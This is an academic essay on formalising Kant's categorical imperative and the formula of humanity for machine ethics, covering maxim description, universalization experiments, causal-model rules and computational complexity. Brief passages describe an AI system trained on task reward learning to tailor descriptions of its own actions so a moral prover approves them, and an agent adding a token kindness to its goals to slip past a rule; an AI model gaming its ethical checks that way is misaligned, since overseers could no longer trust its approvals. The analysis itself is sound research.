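Suppose somebody plans to play tennis at ten on Sunday because the courts are empty then. If everyone with that purpose did the same, the courts would be full and the plan would no longer work. The maxim fails on the practical reading, although playing tennis on Sunday isn't wrong. Philosophers call this a false negative. *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative* (2015) gives the example of someone who decides to withdraw all his savings on 15 April, which would ruin the bank if every customer did it. Singh mentions a man who wants to marry another man in order to spend his life with him. Critics say his maxim fails because humanity would die out if all men did this. Kantians often reply that his maxim is really to marry the man he loves, which everyone could adopt.

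A false positive is a wrong maxim that passes. Singh's example is "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." Few people have that name, so even if every John Doe lied, lenders would still trust borrowers in general and the lie would still work.

Adding a condition to a maxim can help a wrong maxim pass the test as well as a harmless one. *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative* claims that suitable rewording, such as an added condition, can deal with the harmless cases without letting wrong maxims through. The saver, for example, might resolve to withdraw his money unless many other people are doing so. But a borrower might resolve to promise falsely unless many other people are doing so. If everyone adopted the borrower's maxim, false promises would stay rare, so lenders would keep lending and his lie would still work. A program that accepts the saver's condition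 therefore needs a reason to reject the borrower's.

*Formulating Maxims* proposes banning names, dates and times from maxims, a rule that a program could easily apply. The ban excludes John Doe, 15 April and ten o'clock on Sunday, but it allows "when I have seven cousins and a scar on my left hand", which may identify one person as precisely as a name.

A defender of Kant can also answer the John Doe case without restricting maxims, by arguing that if his maxim were a universal law, lenders would know about it and refuse to lend to anyone called John Doe. In her proof about the murderer at the door, Singh similarly assumes that once a maxim is universal, everyone believes that everyone else acts on it. She calls this the heaviest of the proof's three assumptions. The reply is less effective when the wrong does not depend on the victim's trust. A sniper called John Doe could shoot a stranger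 for his wallet even if everyone knew that men of that name did such things.

### The answers of O'Neill and Herman

In the original 1975 edition of her book, O'Neill argued that Kant had solved the problem, because the maxim to test is the one on which the agent actually acts or proposes to act. John Doe would tell the same lie under any other name, so his name is not part of his maxim, even if he says it is.

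To follow O'Neill, a program needs access to the principle that a system actually acts on. A planner's declared goal provides part of that principle. For other systems, a programmer could change one detail at a time and see whether the behaviour changes. If the system still lies when the name is changed, the name does not belong in the maxim. If the tennis player moves to Tuesday when the courts are empty that day, "Sunday" drops out and "when the courts are empty" stays. This method resembles Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition of intention. It also requires predicting what the system would do in situations nobody has observed.

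O'Neill accepted a considerable limitation. People's maxims reflect their ignorance, bias and self-deception, so the test can show only that an agent decided rightly, not that the act was right. Olson mentions Oedipus, who didn't know that the man he killed was his father, so killing his father was not part of his maxim. Similarly, if a self-driving car misclassifies a cyclist as a shadow, its maxim is about shadows and may pass the test even though the car hits the cyclist.

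O'Neill also suggested that agents should do what they can to remove such errors from their maxims. Timmons replies that this advice assumes an answer to the original problem. People can judge an action without knowing which brain processes produce it, so agents must know which kinds of ignorance matter morally before they can follow the advice.

O'Neill later proposed that maxims are an agent's fundamental intentions, stated in fairly general terms, which guide the agent's more specific ones. A program could store an agent's intentions as a hierarchy and test only those at the top. Timmons objects that intentions can be more or less general and that nothing determines which level is right. The choice of level can change the verdict, as it did for Karli's false promise among the 1,000 borrowers.

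Like the early O'Neill, Kahn applies the test to an individual person's maxim, not to an abstract type of maxim. If he is right, a developer can't approve a library of maxims in advance and let a robot choose from it.

Barbara Herman argues in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993) that people need moral knowledge before they apply the categorical imperative. They learn what she calls rules of moral salience and use them to recognize which features of a situation matter. Somebody brought up with these rules notices that a plan involves deceiving a friend and ignores irrelevant details, such as the friend's shoe size. Such rules would help to answer the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's objection, reported by Vaccarino Bremner, that the categorical imperative prohibits acting on maxims that cannot be universal laws but does not test whether a consideration is morally relevant.

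In a later book, *Moral Literacy*, Herman describes the ability to notice such features as a kind of literacy. According to a review in *Metapsychology*, this literacy consists of trained ways of thinking, feeling and being motivated, rather than a set of rules or a single master rule. A program would need a separate component to pick out the relevant facts, for example that somebody will be deceived or has not consented. Programmers could write a list of such facts or train the component on human judgements. Either way, the input to Olson's logic would contain the moral judgements he wanted to leave out of it. Olson cites Herman and O'Neill on this point, and concedes that his logic reduces the need for human moral intuition but may not remove it.

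Timmons uses Kant's formula of humanity to identify the relevant features of an action. In his view, that formula explains what makes acts right or wrong, while the universal law test is a procedure for deciding what to do. A fact belongs in the maxim if it bears on how the act affects people as rational beings, so the maxim should include Jan's false belief about repayment but not John Doe's name. Kant's later lists of duties to oneself and others would give a programmer a partial list of such facts. On this approach, however, the universal law test would depend on a working version of the formula of humanity.

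### What Singh and Olson type in

The user of Singh's system enters each maxim by hand and adds the facts as assumptions. To judge real situations, the system would also need an input parser to turn a description of a situation into a maxim, which Singh leaves to future work. She imagines a drone that must decide whether to bomb a weapons factory beside a hospital. The parser should produce a maxim that mentions the war, the hospital and the aim of ending the fighting quickly. If it left out the hospital, no later step would add it.

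Singh presents John Doe as a limitation of her system, but his lie would be prohibited under her published proof about lying. In her system, circumstances hold for a whole world, so everybody in a John Doe world tells the lie and nobody believes it. If a programmer fixed this so that circumstances could differ between people, the system would permit John Doe's lie.

Olson's maxims leave out circumstances, so they have no place for "when my name is John Doe", and his program replaces any names in the act or purpose. This prevents the simplest kind of tailoring, but leaving out circumstances also excludes ones that matter. Suppose a police officer waves a driver through a red light. Without the officer, the maxim is "I will drive through a red light to get to work", and in the imagined world every commuter drives through red lights. If enough of them crash, the maxim fails, although the driver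 did nothing wrong. Olson plans to look for a safe way to put context back.

Tailoring also remains possible in the purpose. Suppose Karli and Jan are the only candidates for a job, and Karli plans to murder Jan to get it and keep it. A programmer can write "to be hired over Jan" in two ways:

```
Version 1: separate names
  purpose:  HiredOver(karli, job7, jan)
  law:      everyone who wants to be hired over anyone, for any job,
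            murders that person

Version 2: one predicate
  purpose:  HiredOverJanForJob7(karli)
  law:      everyone who wants to be hired over Jan for job 7
            murders somebody
```

In version 1, Jan wants to be hired over Karli, so under the universal law she murders Karli, and Karli's plan fails as before. In version 2, the program finds only Karli's own name to replace. Jan does not want to be hired over herself, so the law does not apply to her and nobody murders Karli. If the other half of the purpose, keeping the job, is equally specific, the contradiction disappears and the maxim passes. Olson does not discuss this case, but it follows from his replacement procedure.

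His own example concerns the act. If the programmer truthfully describes the murder as "Karli destroys a collection of cells", the maxim may pass. In Olson's background facts, murder secures a job only if nobody murders the murderer, but none of these facts concerns destroying cells. Adding the fact that these cells are Jan would not be enough to make the maxim fail. The program replaces the particular collection with "some collection", so the universal law requires Karli's rivals only to destroy some cells or other, which they could do by peeling a potato. The closeness problem for double effect has a similar source, because a narrow description there also separates a death from the act that causes it.

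### Counting the people who would want to do it

People ask "What if everybody did that?" without first choosing a logic, so psychologists can study which description of the act they use. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, studied this using what they call threshold problems, in which an act harms nobody if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do.

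In the main story, 20 holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch far more. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but the fish die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook and knows nobody else will. In one version, the other 19 have no interest in it. In the second, they would all like to use it but refrain because they worry about the fish. John's act has the same actual consequences in both versions.

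Levine and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and excluded 394 who failed control questions. Of the rest, 76% found John's act acceptable when nobody else was interested, but only 44% did when everyone was. Of two further experiments, one removed the danger to the fish. In the other, John ran a tour boat and wanted to use a new motor oil, which would kill the fish if many people used it but would never reduce his own profits.

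| What differed between the versions | Acceptable if permission for all is harmless | Acceptable if permission for all is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the other 19 want the hook | 76% | 44% |
| Whether widespread use would destroy the fish | 93% | 51% |
| Tour boat: whether the others want the oil | 71% | 42% |

The tour boat case counts against the idea that people naturally apply Korsgaard's practical reading. John could still achieve his purpose if everyone used the oil, and 90% of a separate group agreed that he would be no less likely to do so. Participants still judged his act less acceptable when others were interested in using the oil. They seem to have considered the harm to everyone at the lake, which is closer to utilitarian reasoning about an imagined world than to a search for a contradiction.

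Levine and colleagues model this reasoning with a formula. Let *nᵢ* be the number of interested parties, the people who would do the act if they felt free to, and let *U*(*n*) be the total utility when *n* people do it. The probability that somebody judges the act acceptable is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(*τ*(*U*(0) − *U*(*nᵢ*)) + *β*))

Here *τ* determines how strongly the difference in utility affects the judgement, and *β* is a general leaning towards permitting or forbidding. With the illustrative values *τ* = 1, *β* = −1 and a loss of 2 if the fish die out, *P* is about 73% when too few people are interested to harm the fish, because *U*(0) − *U*(*nᵢ*) is 0. If enough are interested to wipe them out, the difference is 2 and *P* falls to about 27%.

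In another experiment, each participant judged John's act for six different numbers of interested people, from 0 to 19. Half of the 700 recruits failed the control questions. Of the rest, 55% always found the act acceptable, 18% never did, and 27% changed their answers, mostly at the point where the fish would begin to suffer. Levine and colleagues fitted the formula to this last group alone. In their answers to the first story they heard, children aged four to eleven also gave permission more often when nobody else wanted to do the same, but 79% of those who heard two stories gave the same answer to both. The experiments therefore support Levine and colleagues' limited claim that universalisation is one way in which some people judge threshold problems.

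The model from Levine and colleagues depends on how many people would act if they felt free to, and how many it takes to cause harm. The logical tests don't use either number. For the false promise, Olson assumes only that at least one other person shares Karli's purpose, and Singh imagines that everyone acts. John learns how many people would act by asking each of his neighbours, which a program usually couldn't do. Counting current users wouldn't work either, because nobody uses the hook even when all 19 others want to.

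This estimate helps the model avoid some false negatives. Levine and colleagues point out that society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but not if everyone felt free to become one, because most people don't want to. Playing tennis on Sundays at ten passes for the same reason, provided few other people want to play then.

The estimate also creates false positives. If only three borrowers in 1,000 would ever make a false promise, letting everyone do so would do little damage to trust, and the model would tend to rate the lie as acceptable. Levine and colleagues do not offer the model as a test for such cases, and they note that "What if everyone did that?" is not the reason robbery is wrong. In *Consistency in action* (2012), first published in 1985, O'Neill points out that many modern universality tests, unlike Kant's, make an act's acceptability depend on what people want or prefer.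 Levine and colleagues' model does too, because it uses the number of interested parties.

The model doesn't determine how to describe the act, either. Levine and colleagues ask whether John's use of the hook on 17 July falls under the rule "Everybody may use the hook" or "Everybody named John may use the hook". If everybody may use it, 20 people are interested and the fish die out, but if only people named John may, perhaps one is interested and the fish survive. The participants who objected to John's act evidently had something like the broader rule in mind, although nobody had told them which to use. People may therefore share habits of description that a machine could learn.

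### Could a language model write the maxim?

Singh suggests that machine learning systems might learn to produce maxims. Sanwoolu proposes the categorical imperative as a framework for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The framework would guide the creation of maxims for an AI system and then test whether they could be universal laws. Sanwoolu also considers the objection that Kantian ethics cannot provide guidance on forming maxims.

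A language model is a plausible candidate for describing the action because it has learned from many human descriptions of actions. If told that Karli stabbed Jan to get a job, it will probably call the act "murder" rather than "destroying a collection of cells". But the verdict can also depend on whether the model describes the purpose as "to get money" or "to get money for travel", so it would have to make such choices consistently.

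Neither Singh nor Olson provides evidence that it would. Singh does mention Delphi, a program trained on human moral judgements, whose early versions gave the verdict that the user should commit genocide if it made everyone happy. This is weak evidence about the models of 2026, because Delphi dates from 2021 and produced verdicts instead of maxims, but it shows how a few words from the user can lead a trained system to an absurd answer.

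A researcher could test whether the verdict is stable by describing one act in 20 ways, having the model extract a maxim from each description, and running all 20 maxims through the same theorem prover. She could then add names, dates and other irrelevant details to the descriptions and count how often the verdict changes. A stable verdict could still be wrong, since the model could leave the hospital out of every maxim.

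It also matters which model writes the maxim. Suppose a developer trains a system to complete tasks and lets it describe its own actions to the prover. The system completes more tasks and earns more reward when its descriptions pass, so training could teach it to tailor its maxims as John Doe does. A separate model that isn't rewarded for getting the action approved would not have this particular incentive.

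## Can the rule against using people merely as means be formalised?

To follow Timmons in choosing what goes into a maxim, a program would first need a working version of the formula of humanity. Kroy's 1976 formalisation covered only part of it. Lindner and Bentzen went further and programmed it in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018). Singh counts their version among the first.

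Lindner and Bentzen had a practical reason for choosing the formula of humanity over the universal law test. Powers had only suggested ways of formalising that test, whereas the formula of humanity concerns means and ends, which a causal model can already represent. They also think the formula still appeals to people today, many of whom feel that it is wrong to use somebody without considering how it affects that person.

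### People in a causal model

Lindner and Bentzen call their descriptions *Kantian causal agency models*. Like other HERA models, these contain actions, background conditions, consequences, the goals of each action, and equations for what causes what. Kantian models also include a list of persons, including the agent, and a relation that records whether an action or consequence affects a person positively or negatively, but not by how much. One fact *causes* another if both hold and the second would not hold without the first.

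The definitions are as follows:

- An action treats a person as an *end* if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none of its goals affects that person negatively.
- Under *Reading 1*, an action treats a person as a *means* if the action itself, or something it causes, affects that person and also causes one of the goals.
- Under *Reading 2*, an action treats a person as a *means* if the action itself, or something it causes, affects that person at all.
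- An action is permissible if it treats everyone whom it treats as a means as an end too.

Under either reading, an agent can treat people as means by making them better off. Lindner and Bentzen consider Reading 1 closer to the everyday idea of using someone and Reading 2 closer to what some people expect of Kantian ethics, but they leave the choice to the modeller.

In their version of the false promise, Bob borrows $100 from Alice and intends to keep it:

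```
Action      borrow
Equation    Bob keeps the $100 forever  :=  borrow
Affects     borrow:                      Bob +, Alice −
            Bob keeps the $100 forever:  Bob +, Alice −
Goal        Bob keeps the $100 forever
```

Borrowing affects Alice, and Bob could not keep the money without first borrowing it. He therefore treats her as a means under both readings. His only goal affects her negatively, so he does not treat her as an end, and the action is impermissible. This verdict agrees with Kant and with most people's judgement.

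### The switch and the flowers

In the switch case, whether pulling the lever is permissible depends on the reading. The goal of pulling it is the survival of the five, and the death of the sixth person affects him negatively. If the lever were pulled and he somehow survived, the five would still survive, so his death does not cause the goal. Under Reading 1 he is therefore not a means, and pulling is permissible. Under Reading 2 he is a means because the action causes something that affects him, and pulling is impermissible because none of the goals benefits him. Bentzen and Lindner (2017), the conference version of the paper, gives both verdicts and adds that doing nothing is permissible under either reading.

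The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* describes an account of use that supports Reading 1 here. A pilot who bombs enemy soldiers and foresees that bystanders will be hurt does not use the bystanders, because he does nothing to them to achieve his aim. Reading 2 is also very strict about harmless acts. Under Reading 2, a woman who sings on her walk for her own pleasure, knowing that a passing runner enjoys it, treats the runner as a means. To avoid this, she would have to stop singing or make the runner's enjoyment one of her goals.

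In another of Lindner and Bentzen's examples, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy when she sees how pleased Alice is. His only goal is Celia's happiness. Alice is a means because her happiness affects her and causes Celia's, but no goal benefits her. The gift is therefore impermissible under both readings, although it makes two people happy and harms nobody. If Bob adds Alice's happiness to his goals, the gift becomes permissible.

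Lindner and Bentzen accept this verdict and call the first gift immoral. They point out that the rule is demanding, since it requires a taxi passenger to have the driver's earnings among her goals, and somebody who fights off a murderer to have keeping the murderer out of jail among his. Many philosophers would not go this far. Derek Parfit imagined a gangster who sees a barista as a mere tool for getting coffee but pays for it like anyone else. Parfit thought the gangster's attitude was bad but buying the coffee was not wrong. Lindner and Bentzen's rule would forbid the purchase, because the sale benefits the barista and gets the gangster his coffee, but her benefit is not one of his goals.

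### Using a harm and using a person

The means condition in the doctrine of double effect rules out an act if a *harm* helps to bring about the goal. The formula of humanity rules out an act if a *person* helps to bring about the goal and the goal does not include that person's good. Each can therefore forbid an act that the other permits.

Suppose a trolley is heading for five people, and its emergency brake is wired to a chair beside the track. The agent offers the chair to a tired stranger, who gladly sits down, and her weight applies the brake. Double effect permits the offer, because nobody is harmed and five people live. But sitting down affects the stranger positively and causes the agent's goal of saving the five, so she is a means under Lindner and Bentzen's definitions. Unless her comfort is also one of the agent's goals, the offer is impermissible and the agent must let the five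 die.

The opposite disagreement arises when Bob has his leg amputated to save his life. Lindner and Bentzen note that double effect, strictly applied, never allows a bad means to a good end. Their own rule permits the amputation because Bob's survival benefits Bob. It would also permit the care robot's lie about the junkyard, although HERA's version of double effect forbids the lie and few Kantians would welcome this result. The elderly man's false belief makes him a means, but the robot's goal is his health, so he is also an end.

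| Case | Is a harm used as a means? | Is a person used who is not also an end? (Reading 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | No: pass | No: pass |
| Footbridge | Yes: **fail** | Yes: **fail** |
| Chair wired to the brake | No: pass | Yes: **fail** |
| Amputation to save one's own life | Yes: **fail** | No: pass |
| Care robot's lie | Yes: **fail** | No: pass |

A system meant to respect both principles therefore needs two separate checks. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a deontological agent in which one article forbids intending harm as a means or an end, and another forbids using a person merely as a means to other people's welfare.

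Checking whether a person, rather than a harm, is used as a means can help with the closeness problem. When a programmer splits the footbridge case into "the body blocks the track" and "the man is dead", the deletion test classifies the death as a side effect. In a Kantian model, the programmer can also record that blocking the track affects the man. The man then counts as a means, even if the agent needed only his body, not his death. This resembles Quinn's revision of double effect, but it works only if the programmer records that effect. If the programmer lists only the death as affecting him, the push passes Reading 1.

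Under Reading 1, it is hard to distinguish a person who is useful from one who is in the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an usher who pushes a spectator aside to reach a child about to fall from a balcony. The push affects the spectator and is necessary for saving the child, so under Reading 1 the spectator is a means and the rescue is impermissible. Some philosophers reply that the usher does not use the spectator, because she does not intend his presence to contribute to the rescue. A program could check for this by removing the spectator from the model. The usher would then reach the child more easily, whereas on the footbridge the five would die without the heavy man.

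### Duties to oneself and duties to help

Kant held that people can treat themselves merely as means, for example by killing themselves. The same definitions cover this case because the agent is on the list of persons. Lindner and Bentzen model another man called Bob, who is in great pain and wants to die. The action affects him and causes his death, which is his goal, so he treats himself as a means. They argue that he cannot benefit from this goal because it destroys him. He is therefore not an end, and suicide is impermissible, whether the modeller marks the act itself as positive or negative for Bob.

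This verdict depends on how the modeller describes the goal. Bob wants to die to end his pain. If the modeller makes "Bob is no longer in pain" the goal and records it as good for him, the same definitions permit suicide. Lindner and Bentzen could reply that a dead man can't enjoy relief, but they would then have to explain why death can still be bad for the sixth person in the trolley case, who won't be there to suffer from it either. They could answer that death deprives that person of a life he would have wanted, but whether this is also true of Bob is part of the dispute about suicide.

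Kant also thought that people have a duty to develop their talents, and Lindner and Bentzen concede that their model fails to capture it. Someone who could become a great artist but prefers to be lazy benefits from either goal, so the model permits both choices. Lindner and Bentzen did not want to add an audience who would enjoy the art, because Kant regarded developing one's talents as a duty to oneself.

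Lindner and Bentzen need an extra rule to account for the duty to help others. Suppose Alice is drowning, and Bob can rescue her or do nothing. Doing nothing is permissible under both readings, because he is not using her. They add a *meritorious principle*, which requires choosing, among the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. Rescuing Alice benefits one person and doing nothing benefits nobody, so Bob must rescue her.

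The meritorious principle brings back a kind of counting. At the switch, Reading 1 permits pulling the lever, and the principle then requires it because pulling has five intended beneficiaries and doing nothing has none. Except in ties, the principle requires the action with the most intended beneficiaries, so it also removes the choice that Kant's imperfect duty leaves people.

Under Reading 2, whether Bob may let Alice drown depends on how the modeller writes one equation. Lindner and Bentzen write that she drowns if there has been an accident and Bob does *not rescue* her. Bob always either rescues or refrains, never both, so the modeller could equally write that she drowns if there has been an accident and Bob *refrains*. The two equations agree in every situation the model allows, but they lead to opposite verdicts because the program checks for causes by switching off one fact at a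 time. With the first equation, switching off "refrain" changes nothing, because "rescue" is still false, so refraining remains permissible. With the second, switching it off saves Alice, so refraining causes her death. She is then a means under Reading 2 without being an end, and refraining becomes impermissible.

### Where the modeller puts the plus and minus signs

Olson objects that Lindner and Bentzen base moral evaluation on an informal and subjective notion of what affects people. The program relies on the modeller's list of who benefits or suffers instead of working this out itself.

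Reading 1 distinguishes the switch from the footbridge only if the modeller lists the harm to the sixth person under his death and not under the action that causes it. In the switch model, only the death has a minus for him, and the action "pull" has no sign. In the loan model, the action "borrow" itself has a minus for Alice. A modeller could truthfully give "pull" a minus for the sixth person too, since pulling the lever kills him. Pulling also causes the five to survive, so he would then be a means even under Reading 1, and pulling the lever would be impermissible.

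The definition has another loophole because it records whether an effect helps or harms a person, but not how much. Suppose the agent on the footbridge hands the heavy man a chocolate as it pushes him, and its goals are that the five live and that the man has a chocolate. One goal benefits him, and no goal harms him, because his death is only a means. Under the definition, the agent therefore treats him as an end, and the push is permissible under both readings. Neither Lindner and Bentzen nor Olson discusses this case, but any agent that can add a small kindness to its goals could get round the rule in the same way. A better definition would have to weigh the goals' effects on a person against the means' effects on him, which requires amounts as well as plus and minus signs.

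Lindner and Bentzen describe their work as a rational reconstruction of Kant's central ideas. They say they aim to show that their interpretation can be useful in machine ethics, not to get close to a correct interpretation of Kant. This is a fair answer to the objection that their notation, such as plus and minus signs, does not appear in Kant, but a weaker answer to Olson, who questions whether the verdicts rest on anything more than the modeller's opinion.

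The seriousness of the objection depends on how the models are used. Lindner and Bentzen hope the models will help people compare moral views. Two people who disagree about the switch can find the exact entry on which they differ, which is an advantage for that purpose. Lindner and Bentzen also want robots such as self-driving cars and care robots to make moral judgements automatically. Somebody would then have to supply the signs for situations that nobody has discussed, and truthful entries could still lead to opposite verdicts.

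### Consent

Many Kantians would explain the wrong of the false promise differently. *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) says it is wrong because it deceives the lender and forces her into a situation she has not agreed to. Lindner and Bentzen's model of the loan contains no promise, belief or agreement. The same model could represent Alice knowingly giving Bob the $100 as a present, since she would still be $100 poorer and he would still keep the money. To permit the gift, the modeller would have to delete the minus for Alice from Bob's goal, and then either delete her other minus or give Bob a goal that benefits her.

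The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several ways of making consent precise. O'Neill holds that an agent uses someone merely as a means if that person cannot consent to the use, and that a person can consent only if they could prevent the use by refusing. A mugger's victim cannot consent in this sense, because the mugger will take the wallet anyway. Korsgaard asks whether the agent's behaviour prevents the other person from choosing whether to contribute to the agent's end. Kleingeld asks whether the agent, as a matter of moral principle, makes the use conditional on the other person's actual consent.

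A programmer could add part of this to a causal model. The program would set "Alice agrees" to false and check whether Bob still gets the money. This test catches the mugger but not the false promise, because Alice can refuse to lend. The program would also have to set "Alice knows that Bob will not repay" to true and check whether she still agrees. She presumably wouldn't, so she did not agree to what Bob was doing. The programmer would need to know how Alice would react, and which of the many things she doesn't know are relevant to her consent.

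Consent-based accounts also give doubtful results in some cases that Lindner and Bentzen's rule handles well. Critics object that, on O'Neill's account, a passer-by who resuscitates a collapsed jogger uses him merely as a means, because the jogger cannot consent. Kleingeld's account has a similar problem with a doctor who tries an experimental treatment on an unconscious patient because nothing else could save him. Lindner and Bentzen's rule permits both actions, provided that the person's survival is among the goals. Consent is not always enough, either. If a poor mother agrees to become a rich man's slave so that he will pay for her children's schooling, many people would still say that he is just using her, even if she fully understands the arrangement.

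Kleingeld's condition would be the hardest to add, because it depends on the agent's principle as well as the other person's consent. Two borrowers may ask Alice for money and receive it with her full agreement, although one would have stolen it if she had refused. Their actions, goals and effects on her are the same, so a model of what happened cannot distinguish them. The program would also need information about what each borrower would have done if she had refused.

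## Is utilitarian counting really the easier principle?

Utilitarian counting has a short definition, but a program that applies it to a larger planning problem may have to do far more work than one that checks double effect. The count also depends on numbers that somebody has to supply.

### What P, co-NP and PSPACE mean

Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the input, usually in the worst case. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, introduces it with a salad bar. A customer who takes every ingredient he likes has to look at each one once, so 30 ingredients take 30 steps. But some ingredients taste good alone and terrible together, so a customer who wants the best possible salad has to consider every combination, and 30 ingredients make 1,073,741,823 salads. At one salad per second, this would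 take him about 34 years, and each further ingredient would double the time.

Three classes of yes-or-no questions matter here:

- *P* contains the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. "Does this salad contain anything I dislike?" is in P.
- *co-NP* contains the questions for which every correct "no" has short evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. "Is this the best salad?" is an example, because one better salad proves that the answer is no. Proving that the answer is yes may require going through all the others.
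- *PSPACE* contains the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Every problem in P is also in co-NP, and every problem in co-NP is also in PSPACE. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem there. Most computer scientists believe that co-NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems have no fast methods, but nobody has proved it. Problems that are not known to be complete sometimes turn out to have fast methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of testing whether a number is prime, for which no polynomial-time method was known until 2004.

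### Checking a finished plan

Lindner and colleagues showed that checking whether a given plan is permissible takes polynomial time if only the action labels are checked, but is co-NP-complete under double effect and PSPACE-complete under utilitarianism.

A program checks the labels by going through the plan once and looking for a negative number, so a plan twice as long takes twice as long to check.

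Four of the five conditions for double effect are also quick to check, but the ban on using harm as a means is difficult. If 20 actions in a plan each produce the same harm, the deletion test has to cover 1,048,576 subsets. If a program finds a subset that shows the plan violates the ban, anyone can check the result by deleting those effects and running the simulation again. To approve the plan, the program may have to try every subset. Lindner and colleagues prove this by constructing plans in which choosing what to delete is equivalent to solving a hard logic puzzle. Most plans are easier to check. If 20 actions each produce a *different* harm, the program needs only 20 further simulations, each with one harm deleted.

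The evidence that a plan fails the utilitarian test is a better state and a way of reaching it. That evidence may be far too long to write down, because the better state may be reachable only through a very long sequence of actions. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The finished tower can be described by listing which peg each disc is on, but with 20 discs the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

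The search still needs little memory. To find out whether an agent can get from one state to another within a billion moves, a program can try each state as a halfway point and check the two halves separately, dividing each half in the same way. After about 30 divisions, each part is a single move. The program only has to remember one halfway point per division, although it may take impractically long to run. Repeating this for every state with a higher total settles the utilitarian question, which is therefore in PSPACE.

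To prove that the question is also complete for PSPACE, Lindner and colleagues turn an arbitrary planning problem into a moral one. Suppose that a robot can push crates around a crowded warehouse, and nobody knows whether it can get them into a certain arrangement. A programmer adds two buttons:

```
Button 1:  works at any time                        Ann gets lunch   +1
Button 2:  works only if the crates are arranged    Ben gets lunch   +1

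Goal: Ann gets lunch.  Everything else is worth 0.
```

The robot plans to press button 1 and stop, for a total of 1. If it could arrange the crates, it could press both buttons and reach 2, so its plan would be impermissible. If it could not, 1 would be the best possible total and the plan would be permissible. Any program that checks utilitarian permissibility must therefore also determine whether the robot can arrange the crates. The same construction works for every planning problem, and deciding whether a planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete. The sums in this example are trivial, so all the difficulty is in finding out which states the robot can reach.

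### What makes double effect cheaper

Utilitarian counting is the easiest of the principles for programmers to write down, and double effect is much harder. The complexity results reverse that order. This is consistent with a view that Stenseke reports many machine ethics researchers hold, that rules are less demanding to compute than consequences.

A machine can check action labels with little computation because somebody has already made the moral judgements they record. Stenseke makes a similar point about rules in general. A machine that has stored the right action for every situation can respond at once, but the memory must first be filled. If 30 independent yes-or-no facts describe each situation, the memory needs more than a billion entries. The machine must also recognise which situation it is in, and the stored action must be right every time that situation occurs.

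In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Stenseke and Balkenius measured how much storing rules reduces the resources a program uses. They simulated ten situations in which the available actions had values between −40 and +40, which the agent did not know at first. Two algorithms tried every action. One recorded all the values and compared them whenever a situation came up again, while the other saved the best action in each situation as a rule. Both found the best actions, but the second used one twentieth of the resources. However, it had to find its rules by trial and error, which meant trying actions with very bad results, so a hospital robot could not responsibly learn its rules that way.

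Utilitarian machines can store rules too. Stenseke notes that Bentham, Mill and Henry Sidgwick treated utility as a standard for judging actions, not a procedure to follow before each one. A utilitarian machine might stop at red lights because doing so generally has good results, without predicting the results of each stop. It would be about as fast as a machine that reads labels, but someone would have to establish that its rules lead to the best results.

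The other reason the five conditions take little computation to check is that they require only a total above 0, which a program can read off the final state. A utilitarian who accepted any positive total could run the same check in polynomial time. Lindner and colleagues' result therefore compares a principle that requires the best outcome with one that allows any good enough outcome.

A stricter version of double effect loses this advantage. Suppose a woman is trapped behind a wall in the warehouse. The robot can free her by breaking the wall, but this injures a bystander. It can free her without injuring anyone only if it first gets the crates into the right arrangement. Her freedom is worth +2, the injury −1 and everything else 0. Breaking the wall passes all five conditions if its label is 0, since the total is +1 and the injury does not help to free her. But if the doctrine also requires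 the *least harmful* route to the goal, the program has to find out whether the robot can arrange the crates. This requirement makes checking double effect PSPACE-complete as well.

Lindner and colleagues do not discuss this version, but they prove the same result for a principle based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics. The principle forbids a plan if another plan would have avoided at least one of the harms in the first plan's final state. In both trolley cases it forbids every option, because whoever dies would have lived under the other choice.

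The earlier repair takes much less computation. It compares a plan's total only with the total for doing nothing, so it needs just one more simulation.

A limit on the number of actions can remove this difference in difficulty by making the utilitarian check easier. If the robot's battery allows only 50 actions, any better plan has at most 50 actions, so it is short enough to serve as evidence against the plan being judged. As long as such limits grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, the utilitarian check is in co-NP, like the check for double effect.

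These results all concern existing plans. Finding a plan that satisfies double effect is at least as hard as ordinary planning. In a problem where every action has the label 0, the goal is worth +1 and nothing else has a value, every plan that reaches the goal is permissible. The program therefore has to solve the whole planning problem to find one. Double effect saves work for someone checking finished plans, but not for a robot that has to make its own.

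### When a proof search never ends

The universal law test raises a different computational problem. In Olson's logic, a maxim is permissible only if no contradiction follows, and the background facts use the first-order quantifiers "every" and "some". In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every set of first-order statements, whether it contains a contradiction. A program that works through all possible proofs will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but otherwise it may search forever.

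The prover can therefore always confirm eventually that a maxim is impermissible, but it cannot always confirm that one is permissible. A developer would have to impose a time limit. A prover that treated a maxim as permissible if it found no contradiction within a minute would never forbid a permissible maxim, but it would let through every bad one whose contradiction takes longer to find. Forbidding every maxim still undecided at the limit would be safer, but would also rule out harmless acts whose consistency is hard to establish. The deontic cognitive event calculus has a related problem, because some of its conditions also depend on what the program cannot prove.

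A program can sometimes confirm that a maxim is permissible by building an imagined world in which the maxim, its universal law and the background facts all hold. Tools such as Nitpick, which Singh used to check her axioms, search for finite worlds of this kind. But some consistent statements are true only in infinite worlds. For example, if there is at least one lender, and every lender has borrowed from an older one, there must be infinitely many lenders.

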